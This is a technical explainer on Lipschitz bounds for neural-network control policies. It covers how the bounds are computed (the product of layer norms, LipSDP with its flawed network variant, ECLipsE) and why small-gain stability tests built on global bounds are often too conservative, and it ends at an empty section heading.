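# Lipschitz bounds on neural-network policies and why global ones are often too conservative for control

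## Policies, feedback loops and the Lipschitz constant

In control engineering and reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Engineers now often train a neural network to be the policy, and nobody can tell how such a network will behave by looking at its weights. One of the simplest facts one can prove about the network is a Lipschitz bound, a number that caps how much the output can change per unit change in the input. With that number and a model of the machine being controlled, engineers can sometimes prove that the machine will settle down instead of oscillating or running away. But the bound leaves out most of what a policy does, and proofs that rest on it fail for many controllers that work well. Engineers call a test conservative when it never passes an unsafe system but fails many safe ones.

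### A pendulum and its controller

A standard example is a rod that a motor must balance upright. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used a pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m whose motor delivers at most 0.7 newton-metres of torque. The pendulum is the plant, the physical or simulated system under control. Its state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The policy, a network with two layers of 32 neurons that they trained by reinforcement learning, reads both numbers and returns a torque u. The motion follows

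ml² · dω/dt = mgl sin θ − μω + u,

where m is the mass, l the length, g the acceleration of gravity and μ a friction coefficient. The product mgl is about 0.74 here, so near the top gravity adds roughly 0.74 newton-metres of toppling torque per radian of tilt. The policy has to push back harder than that.

Each torque changes the angle, which is part of the next observation, so the plant and policy form a closed loop. The loop needs its own analysis because a policy whose response looks sensible at every observation can still overcorrect repeatedly, with growing swings.

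The pendulum is at an equilibrium when it is upright and motionless with zero torque, because it then stays where it is. Yin and colleagues set the network's biases to zero so that it outputs exactly zero torque in this state. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every trajectory that starts close enough stays close and converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to the equilibrium. Simulation can test thousands of starting states but never all of them, so people want a proof.

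Asymptotic stability describes how a system behaves when it starts away from equilibrium and is then left alone. Real machines are also disturbed while they run, and engineers measure the effect with the L2 gain. This is the worst-case ratio of output size to input size, where the size of a signal is the square root of its energy, ‖y‖ = √(∫|y(t)|² dt). In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) add a disturbance e to the policy's action, such as the random exploration of a policy that is still learning, and bound the size of the resulting observations. They call the loop stable if the gain is finite. With a gain of 3, a disturbance with one unit of energy can produce at most nine units of energy in the observations.

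### The Lipschitz constant

A policy π has the Lipschitz bound L if

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of observations x and y. The smallest L that satisfies the inequality is the Lipschitz constant. If the pendulum policy has constant 2, two observations that lie 0.01 apart never lead to torques more than 0.02 newton-metres apart.

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector, and the constant depends on which norm is used. For the policy u = −(3θ + 4ω), the constant is 5 if the observation (θ, ω) is measured by its Euclidean length, 7 if by its largest absolute entry, and 4 if by the sum of its absolute entries. The constant also depends on units, such as whether angles are in degrees or radians. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) therefore includes the input norm, the output norm and the region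 of inputs in its definition. The Euclidean norm for both inputs and outputs is the usual default in control, and it is used here unless another is named.

A global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local one covers only pairs inside a stated region. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained a network to swing a pendulum up from any position and mapped its torque over all angles and velocities. The map had sharp boundaries where the torque flipped sign. The global constant of such a policy is the slope at its steepest boundary, even if the torque changes slowly elsewhere. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) states more generally that no single global constant suits every part of the input space. A local constant is never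 larger than the global one, but a proof that uses it must also show that the closed loop never leaves the region.

### The true constant, upper bounds and samples

Any number above the Lipschitz constant is also a valid Lipschitz bound, but authors do not always distinguish the two. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes them explicitly. It defines a function as γ-Lipschitz for any γ that satisfies the inequality, and the constant as the smallest such γ. Earlier literature gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, as 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that it is 1/4, so 1 is a valid bound but not the constant.

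Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice, people bound it from both sides. The upper bound is proved from the weights, and the lower bound is the steepest slope found by sampling many inputs. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports both for a small classifier with two inputs. The steepest slope at the training points was 135.8. Sampling a million points across the whole input square raised that to 144.2, while the simplest upper bound, a product of one number per layer, was 389.1. A million points cover a two-dimensional square densely, so most of the gap between 144.2 and 389.1 is probably slack in the upper bound. Sampling can't support the same conclusion for a policy that reads dozens of sensors or a camera image, because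 the samples cover too little of the input space.

A safety proof needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, because a sampled estimate may miss the pair of inputs with the steepest change in output. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, a 2026 paper, uses a proved upper bound for the policy. For the simulated building, whose equations yield no closed-form constants, it uses the largest ratio of output change to input change among pairs of recorded data points. New data could exceed that maximum, so a guarantee that uses both numbers is only as reliable as the recorded data.

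### Slopes and kinks

For a differentiable policy the constant has a more concrete form. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For the pendulum it is a single row of two slopes, torque per radian of tilt and torque per unit of angular velocity. The spectral norm of a matrix, equal to its largest singular value, is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Now move in a straight line from x to y. At no point on the way does the output change faster than the spectral norm of J there, so the total change is at most the largest such norm times the length of the line. And a short step from the steepest point, in the direction that J stretches most, comes as close to that rate as one likes. Hence

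L = the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of ‖J(x)‖₂ over all x.

The argument holds only if the whole line lies inside the region, so Luo and colleagues state the equality for convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

Many networks use the ReLU, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero and no derivative there. At a kink, the generalized Jacobian consists of the limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the largest norm of any matrix in the generalized Jacobian gives the Lipschitz constant. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them, so the kinks cannot raise the maximum. *LipBaB* (2021), an algorithm for computing exact Lipschitz constants, therefore maximises over the smooth points alone.

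Automatic differentiation software can still return the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a slope of 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so it reports a slope of 2 for this function at that point. They also prove that such cases are vanishingly rare, because the ReLU networks that fail their sufficient condition for correct derivatives have measure zero among all possible weight settings.

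### From an inequality to a proof

Squaring both sides of the Lipschitz inequality and moving everything to one side gives

L² · ‖x − y‖² − ‖π(x) − π(y)‖² ≥ 0.

The Lipschitz bound ‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, once squared, is a quadratic constraint, meaning a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies and that can replace the component's exact description in a proof. If the policy outputs zero at zero, setting y = 0 gives ‖π(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖ at every instant. Squaring this and summing over time shows that the policy's own L2 gain is at most L.

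*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies the same technique to individual neurons. The slopes of the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh functions always lie between 0 and 1, and the paper expresses this as a quadratic constraint on each neuron.

Quadratic constraints are convenient because one can add them up. Consider a toy plant with a single state x that halves at every step when left alone and to which the policy adds its action u, so that the next state is 0.5x + u. Suppose all that is known of the policy is that it outputs zero at zero and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4. Then 0.16x² − u² ≥ 0. The loop settles if x² shrinks at every step. Take the change in x² over one step and add 2.5 times the constraint:

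(0.5x + u)² − x² + 2.5 · (0.16x² − u²) = −0.35x² + xu − 1.5u².

The right-hand side is negative for all x and u except when both are zero. The added term is never negative, so the change in x² must be negative. Every policy with a constant of 0.4 or less is therefore safe on this plant.

The only step that took ingenuity was choosing the multiplier 2.5, and a computer can do that. With many states, x² is replaced by a general quadratic xᵀPx, called a Lyapunov function, which is an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory. The computer searches for a matrix P and one multiplier per constraint that make the total negative in every direction. Whether a quadratic expression keeps its sign in every direction depends only on the eigenvalues of its matrix. After a change of sign, the search is therefore a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem whose constraints require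 matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Because the problem is convex, any locally best solution is also globally best. If the solver finds suitable values, they prove that the loop is stable. If none exist, the loop may still be stable, but the description of the policy is too weak to show it.

### Two ways to be conservative

A test built on a global bound can reject a safe policy for two unrelated reasons.

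One reason a sound policy can fail the test is that the computed bound is loose. On the toy plant, suppose the policy's true constant is 0.3, well below the limit, but the algorithm overestimates it by a factor of 2.7, about the ratio of Khromov and Singh's upper bound to the estimate from their densest sample. The computed bound is then 0.81, and the policy fails. A more accurate algorithm would fix this without any change to the policy or the test.

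The Lipschitz constant is also a coarse description of a policy, and a better algorithm for computing it doesn't change that. The policies u = −0.9x and u = +0.9x both have a Lipschitz constant of 0.9. The first makes the next state −0.4x, which decays faster than the 0.5x the plant would produce without control. The second makes it 1.4x, which grows without limit. A stability test that uses only the constant has to reject both policies, because it can't accept the first without also accepting the second. Separate lower and upper limits on each slope would give the test the sign of the response, which the constant leaves out.

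A global Lipschitz constant can also be conservative because it ignores where the system is. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) analyses networks that imitate, with some error δ, a controller that re-plans at every step. The proof tracks a value function, which gives the cost of the best plan from each state. Using a global Lipschitz constant for that function, the proof shows that the system ends up within a distance of order √δ from its target, but using a bound that tightens near the target reduces this distance to order δ. For δ = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors, the distances are 0.01 and 0.0001. Although this Lipschitz constant is for the value function and not the policy, the global bound is conservative in a similar way, since the system is identical in both analyses and only the bound on the function changes.

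A Lipschitz limit cannot certify that a policy will keep the pendulum upright without further information about the policy. A policy that always outputs zero torque has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it satisfies every Lipschitz limit, but the rod still falls over. Jin and Lavaei avoid this problem by assuming that the plant is already stable without the learned policy, if necessary because an older controller stabilizes it. Yin and colleagues kept the unstable pendulum and included the network's actual weights in the semidefinite program.

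## Computing an upper bound for a trained network

A network with one output that adds up n ReLU neurons computes f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x), where each w is the weight vector of one neuron. At almost every input, each neuron is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The gradient of f is then the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any input produces. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, each of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns occurs at some input, so finding the constant means finding the subset of the vectors with the longest sum. With 50 neurons, there are about 10¹⁵ subsets.

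Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, used this construction to prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the on/off pattern, and maximising such a function over a hypercube is a standard NP-hard problem. Algorithms such as LipBaB find the exact constant of small networks but can take exponential time. For larger policies, people compute an upper bound that is somewhat loose but takes reasonable time.

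### Multiplying the layer norms

The cheapest upper bound follows from the fact that Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds another. Luo and colleagues prove this by applying the definition twice:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − y‖.

A feedforward network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer maps z to Wz + b. The bias b cancels when one subtracts two outputs, so the layer's constant is the spectral norm of W. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K, this gives

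L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ · … · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂.

With sigmoid neurons, each activation layer contributes a further factor of 1/4. Spectral norms are easy to compute by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux implement this with automatic differentiation, so it also works for convolutional layers, whose matrices can be too large to write down.

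The product of the layers' spectral norms is a loose bound when the layers stretch different directions, as they usually do. Suppose W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, while W₂ does the reverse. Both spectral norms are 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers multiply each coordinate by 0.2, and a ReLU between them can only set coordinates to zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.2.

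The product is exact only if each activation layer maps the most stretched output direction of one weight matrix onto the input direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation layer can usually only partly align these directions, because it just scales each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1. Scaman and Virmaux prove that for two random directions in a very wide layer, the best alignment it can achieve is 1/π. If each matrix also has a single dominant direction, the product is too large by a factor of at least about π per activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers.

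They also measured the slack for trained networks, whose weights aren't random. They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on a function of two inputs, where a grid search gets very close to the true constant. SeqLip, in the third column, is their refinement, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs and searches for the worst on/off pattern between them.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
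|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Between 4 and 10 layers, the steepest slope grew less than threefold, while the product grew almost 600-fold. At 10 layers the product is over 1,000 times too large, and a stability test using it would reject practically any controller. The overestimate is smaller for shallow policies. The pendulum policy of Yin and colleagues has only two hidden layers, and the product for a network of that depth may be too large by a single-digit factor, as it was for the four-layer network here.

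### One multiplier per neuron

Each factor in the product describes one layer in isolation. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* introduced LipSDP, which analyzes the layers together in one semidefinite program.

Feed two different inputs to the network and write Δx for the difference between them. For neuron i, let Δvᵢ be the resulting difference in what goes into its activation function and Δzᵢ the difference in what comes out. Because the slopes of the activation function stay between 0 and 1 (it is "slope-restricted" on that range), Δzᵢ always lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, and the two factors in the following product never have opposite signs:

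Δzᵢ · (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ applies the activation function to each neuron. The biases cancel again, leaving Δv = W₁Δx for the hidden layer and Δy = W₂Δz for the output. The aim is a number ρ such that ‖Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² for every pair of inputs. As with the toy plant, one adds up the constraints with multipliers. Each neuron gets a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, and the computer looks for values that satisfy

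‖W₂Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0 for all Δx and Δz.

The sum is never negative for the real network, so any values that satisfy the inequality prove that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

Let T be the diagonal matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal. After substituting W₁Δx for Δv, the left-hand side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz with the matrix

```
[ −ρI        W₁ᵀT       ]
[ TW₁    W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T     ]
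```

Since ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, finding the smallest ρ for which it has no positive eigenvalue is a semidefinite program.

The same method extends to deeper networks. Every hidden neuron contributes its own constraint and multiplier, and the output term uses the last weight matrix. Each layer's inputs depend only on the previous layer's outputs, so the larger matrix has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it. However, it still has a row for every hidden neuron in the network.

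### The error in the original version

The paper offered three versions of LipSDP, of which LipSDP-Neuron is the one described above. LipSDP-Layer uses one shared multiplier per layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for every pair of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate, but its derivation is wrong, so its result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

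The pair multipliers depend on a lemma that the difference between two neurons is also slope-restricted. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. If the first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1, the first output stays at 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1. The difference between the inputs, first minus second, increases by 0.5, while the same difference between the outputs decreases by 1. The slope is therefore −2, which is outside the lemma's range of 0 to 1.

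They also showed what the error does to a bound. The network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

stays within 0.085 of the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so the difference between their inputs is the same for every x. If the lemma were true, the difference between their outputs would have to be the same for every x as well, and f would be constant. LipSDP-Network accordingly certifies any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound for this network. For control this is worse than a loose bound, because a stability test that relied on it could pass an unsafe policy.

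Dropping the pair multipliers and keeping T diagonal makes the proof valid. Later work has adopted this restriction, including *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), which cites the counterexample as the reason.

Constraints that link neurons can be valid. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives some for layers of ReLU neurons. On a small two-layer network, they lowered the bound by about 6%, from 1.2528 to 1.1817, but increased the computing time from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds.

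### Two networks with two neurons

Two tiny networks show where LipSDP improves on the product and where it can't. Both have one input and two ReLU neurons, with input weights 1 and −1:

- f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|
- g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x

Both networks have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. In each network, both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2.

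For LipSDP, write d for the change in input and a and b for the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. The inputs of the neurons change by d and −d, so the constraints are a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0. Swapping the neurons and reversing the sign of d leaves the problem unchanged, so nothing is lost by giving both neurons the same multiplier λ. It also helps to use the sum s = a + b and the difference t = a − b, because a² + b² = (s² + t²)/2. The weighted constraints then add up to

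2λ[a(d − a) + b(−d − b)] = 2λdt − λs² − λt².

The output of f changes by s. LipSDP therefore needs

s² − ρd² + 2λdt − λs² − λt² = (1 − λ)s² − λ(t − d)² + (λ − ρ)d² ≤ 0

for all s, t and d. The first term requires λ ≥ 1, and the last requires ρ ≥ λ. The smallest possible ρ is 1, with λ = 1, so LipSDP returns the true constant of 1.

The output of g changes by t, and the condition becomes

t² − ρd² + 2λdt − λs² − λt² = −λs² − (λ − 1)t² + 2λdt − ρd² ≤ 0.

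This requires λ > 1. For a given d, the worst case is s = 0 and t = λd/(λ − 1), so ρ must be at least λ²/(λ − 1). This expression is smallest at λ = 2, where it equals 4. LipSDP therefore returns a bound of √4 = 2, which is no better than the product.

No other choice of multipliers could have lowered the bound for g, because the constraints permit a = d and b = −d, which would change the output of g by 2d. Those values require both neurons to be on at once, but in the real network the first is on only for positive x and the second only for negative x. The constraints miss this because each one describes a single neuron, regardless of when the other is on. This omission doesn't loosen the bound for f, because the changes in the two neurons cancel out when both are on.

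On the toy plant from earlier, every policy with a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4 is safe. Scaling both networks by 0.3 gives the policies 0.3|x| and 0.3x, each with a true constant of 0.3. LipSDP certifies 0.3|x| as safe, whereas the product bound of 0.6 would have rejected it. For 0.3x, LipSDP gives a bound of 0.6, so it fails to certify the policy even though the policy is linear with a slope of 0.3.

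The missing information is in the biases. ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same weights as g, but both neurons are active between −1 and 1, so the slope there is 2. A method that uses only the weights must return at least 2 for both networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this argument by constructing single-layer networks with d hidden neurons whose true constant ranges from 0 to a value proportional to d when only the biases change. A bound that is valid for every choice of biases must cover the worst one, and the resulting slack can multiply from layer to layer in a deep network.

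A simpler example of theirs is ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)). The inner neuron never outputs a negative number, so the outer one never turns on and the true constant is 0. The product of the weight norms is a million. LipSDP also gives a million, because a slope of 1 at both neurons satisfies all its constraints. Its bound doesn't depend on the biases, and with a bias of 1 on the outer neuron the network would be that steep just above x = 0. Biases help when the bound only has to hold for a limited region of inputs, because there they narrow the range of slopes each neuron can have. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this.

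### Bounds for larger networks

LipSDP is slow because its matrix has a row for every hidden neuron. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* reports that, on networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 28 seconds for 1,000 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. Tripling the size multiplied the time by 26, close to the factor of 27 expected if time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Ul Abdeen and colleagues report cubic growth for the related semidefinite program in their training method.

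The same timings include a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons, which took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer. This was possible only because the program cut the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied their bounds. Every cut brings back some of the slack of the product bound. ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that if the program is split into an independent condition for each layer, the best solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm. All of LipSDP's advantage over the product bound therefore comes from the links between layers, and a faster method has to preserve as much of them as it can.

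*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the pattern of zeros in the matrix to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, with no loss of accuracy. The set still grows with the depth of the network, and the solver has to handle all the constraints at once.

ECLipsE goes through the network one layer at a time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, first show that the large matrix inequality is equivalent to a chain of small ones. The chain starts with M₀ = I and continues with

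Mₖ = Λₖ − ¼ · ΛₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

where Λₖ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers for layer k, on a slightly different scale from T above. The matrix Mₖ carries everything about the earlier layers that the later ones need. All the M's must be positive definite, and the final bound is the square root of ‖W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖₂.

The steps so far are exact, and the approximation comes from how ECLipsE chooses the multipliers. At each layer, it chooses Λₖ by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for the next weight matrix but no later ones, then keeps Λₖ fixed. The multipliers still satisfy LipSDP's inequality, so the bound is valid, but a joint search over all layers might find a lower one. Running time grows in proportion to depth. Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks, depending on the algorithm, with bounds close to those of the slower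 methods and sometimes tighter.

Their second algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, does away with semidefinite programs. It gives all neurons in layer k the same multiplier, from the formula

λₖ = 2 / ‖WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖₂.

With this choice the bound cannot exceed the product of norms, because Mₖ is at least λₖ/2 times the identity matrix, but it can be well above LipSDP's bound. On the |x| network, the norm in the formula is 2, so λ = 1 and the final bound is √2 ≈ 1.41. ECLipsE uses the output weights to find the best multiplier on this scale, 2, which gives the true constant of 1. On the network for x, both algorithms return 2, as LipSDP does.

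*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later variants of ECLipsE-Fast that keep its layer-by-layer recursion but use other formulas for the multipliers. ECLipsE-SN scales them by spectral norms, ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS use eigenvalue estimates that are quick to compute from the entries of each matrix, and ECLipsE-Shift adds a correction to the diagonal. These variants are about as fast as ECLipsE-Fast and often give tighter bounds.

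EP-LipSDP loses less accuracy but saves less time. It rewrites LipSDP as the problem of minimising a function of eigenvalues, with the same minimum as the original program. Gradient-type methods can then replace the usual semidefinite solvers and use far less memory. Of the scalable methods, Wang and colleagues place EP-LipSDP at the accurate but compute-heavy end and ECLipsE-Fast and its variants at the compute-light end. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable in general than the plain product.

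Rescaling a network's neurons can achieve some of the same gain as these methods without a semidefinite program. A ReLU neuron satisfies ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for every positive c, so dividing all weights into a neuron by 1,000 and multiplying all weights out of it by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged. Such rescaling does change the product of norms, and a bad choice of scale can make it arbitrarily large. It doesn't affect the LipSDP-Neuron bound, because that method's multipliers adjust to the scale of each neuron.

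Kuang and colleagues therefore searched for the scaling that minimises the product. They tested this on a network with three layers of width 100, trained to classify handwritten MNIST digits. The plain product was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered this to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is a little over half of the improvement in about a ninth of the time. In other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser, they found almost no gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds. For a shallow ReLU policy, rescaling is probably worth trying first, because it is quick and leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged.

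### Training with the product as the limit

All these methods assume the network is already trained. Kuang and colleagues argue that if it can still be trained, the simple product bound may be good enough, because training can remove much of the slack.

Their argument starts with a deep network that has no activation functions and has to compute the identity, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Many sets of weight matrices multiply to the identity. They prove that the product of the matrices' norms is smallest, and equal to 1, exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimising the product without changing what the network computes therefore gives an exact bound. Real networks have activation functions, but they too usually have many weight settings that compute nearly the same thing. The authors conclude that penalising the product during training should make the bound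 tight, though they describe their analysis as semi-rigorous.

They add the penalty to the training loss with a weight μ. From time to time they multiply μ by the ratio of the current product to the target, so μ grows while the product is above the target and shrinks once it is below.

They also replace the ReLU. In their networks each neuron outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so the pair passes on small changes at full size and can't go dead like the outer neuron in the example with the million. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

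w · sin(x + b) = (w sin b) · cos x + (w cos b) · sin x.

The effect of the bias b now appears in the output weights, where the spectral norm picks it up.

On MNIST, they trained classifiers under ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100 and compared them with networks whose layers satisfy a limit by construction. The cosine-sine network had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits. At a limit of 100, the loss of Sandwich, an architecture built on LipSDP, was 2.5 times as high. At the three tightest limits, up to 16.7, a different network that satisfies the limit by construction had the lowest loss. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every limit, so the gaps in training loss made little practical difference on this task.

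The second task was to compress digit images to a few numbers and reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz limit of 1 in a norm that the network learned. The cosine-sine network's training error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the best possible linear method. The other networks roughly matched principal component analysis or did worse.

Much of this success seems to come from the new activation function. When Kuang and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks with the same penalty, the loss at a limit of 10 was six times that of the cosine-sine network and more than seven times that of Sandwich. The ReLU networks beat Sandwich only at limits of about 60 and above, and they never beat the linear method on the reconstruction task. A stability proof is likely to need a tight limit, where the plain product did worst with ReLU neurons. Neither task involved a feedback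 loop, so the experiments don't show whether a cosine-sine policy trained this way would control a machine well.

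## From a Lipschitz bound to a stable closed loop

A Lipschitz bound on the policy guarantees something about the closed loop only in combination with a bound on the plant. The usual way to combine them is the small-gain test, which requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than one, so that a disturbance shrinks each time it travels around the loop.

### The small-gain test

Take a linear plant that is stable by itself and starts at rest. It turns the action signal u into the observation signal y, and its L2 gain is g. The policy closes the loop with u = π(y) + e, where e is a disturbance. If π outputs zero at zero and has the Lipschitz bound L, its own gain is at most L, so

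‖y‖ ≤ g‖u‖ ≤ g(L‖y‖ + ‖e‖).

Collecting the terms in ‖y‖ gives (1 − gL)‖y‖ ≤ g‖e‖. If gL < 1, one can divide by the bracket:

‖y‖ ≤ g/(1 − gL) · ‖e‖.

The loop therefore has a finite gain, which is what Jin and Lavaei mean by stability. With g = 1 and L = 0.5, a disturbance of size 1 can produce observations of size at most 2. If gL is 1 or more, the bracket is zero or negative and the inequality no longer limits y.

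Subtracting gL‖y‖ from both sides assumes that ‖y‖ is finite, which is part of what the derivation should prove. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, avoid this small gap by defining gain on signals cut off at a time T. The energy up to any finite T is finite, so the subtraction is valid. The resulting bound has the same constant for every T, so it still holds as T goes to infinity.

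The gain of a linear plant is the highest peak of its frequency response, that is, the largest amplification of any sinusoid at any frequency. A computer can also run the whole test as a semidefinite program. For a plant xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ whose policy reads the full state, the test passes exactly when some positive definite matrix P makes

```
[ AᵀPA − P + I     AᵀPB          ]
[ BᵀPA             BᵀPB − I/L²   ]
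```

negative definite. This matrix has one row per state and one per action, however many neurons the policy contains. The toy plant from earlier, with next state 0.5x + u, has a gain of 2, so the test passes every policy with L below 0.5.

If the policy has biases and doesn't output zero at zero, the same derivation works for the difference between two runs of the loop, because the Lipschitz inequality bounds differences in output in terms of differences in input.

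### A plant with a gain of one

Consider the plant dx/dt = −x + u, with a policy that reads x. Without control, the state decays as e⁻ᵗ. To find the gain, use the fact that 2xu is never more than x² + u²:

d(x²)/dt = −2x² + 2xu ≤ −x² + u².

Integrating from rest shows that the energy of x never exceeds the energy of u, so the gain is at most 1. It is exactly 1 because holding a constant action for a long time brings x to the same value as u. The small-gain test therefore requires L < 1.

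With u = −10x, the closed loop is dx/dt = −11x. After one second the state has shrunk to about 1/60,000 of its starting value, compared with 37% without control. Despite this fast convergence, the test rejects the controller because its Lipschitz constant is ten times the limit.

The test has to reject u = −10x because u = +10x has the same Lipschitz constant, just as u = 0.9x and u = −0.9x share one on the toy plant. With u = +10x, the loop becomes dx/dt = 9x, which multiplies the state by about 8,000 in one second. A better proof could not raise the limit above 1, because for any L of 1 or more, the policy u = Lx fails to settle. Even at L = 1, the loop becomes dx/dt = 0 and the state never returns to zero. So L < 1 is exactly the condition under which all policies with that bound are safe on this plant, but it is still far too strict for u = −10x.

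Khong and van der Schaft prove a general version for a linear time-invariant plant in feedback with any block whose gain is at most α. They show that a single bound on the closed-loop gain holds for all such blocks if and only if the plant's gain is below 1/α.

The small-gain test covers blocks with memory, but a policy that maps the current observation to an action has none. For some plants, the test's limit is therefore too strict even for the set of all memoryless policies. One example is a weight on a spring with a little friction, x″ = −x − 0.2x′ + u, and a policy that reads only the position x. The plant has a gain of about 5 near its resonant frequency, so the test requires the policy's Lipschitz constant L to be below about 0.2. But the spring pulls back with force x, and a policy with L < 1 can't cancel all of that force, so friction still brings the weight to rest. The limit of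 0.2 is needed for a block that cancels the friction by shifting its force a quarter of a period, in step with the velocity, which a memoryless policy that sees only the position can't do.

Whether any of this counts against the test depends on the aim of the analysis. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (Stoorvogel, Lotfifard and Saberi, 2025) reviews over a hundred papers on power converters and criticises many of them for not defining that aim. It points out that checking one known linear loop is trivial, and that more elaborate tools make sense only if the model may be wrong. A trained policy is known, because its weights are available, but replacing it by L treats it as unknown. This discards useful information about a finished policy. It is useful during training, however, because the small-gain derivation still holds if the policy changes from one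 moment to the next, provided that it keeps outputting zero at zero and L stays under the limit.

### Putting the sign back

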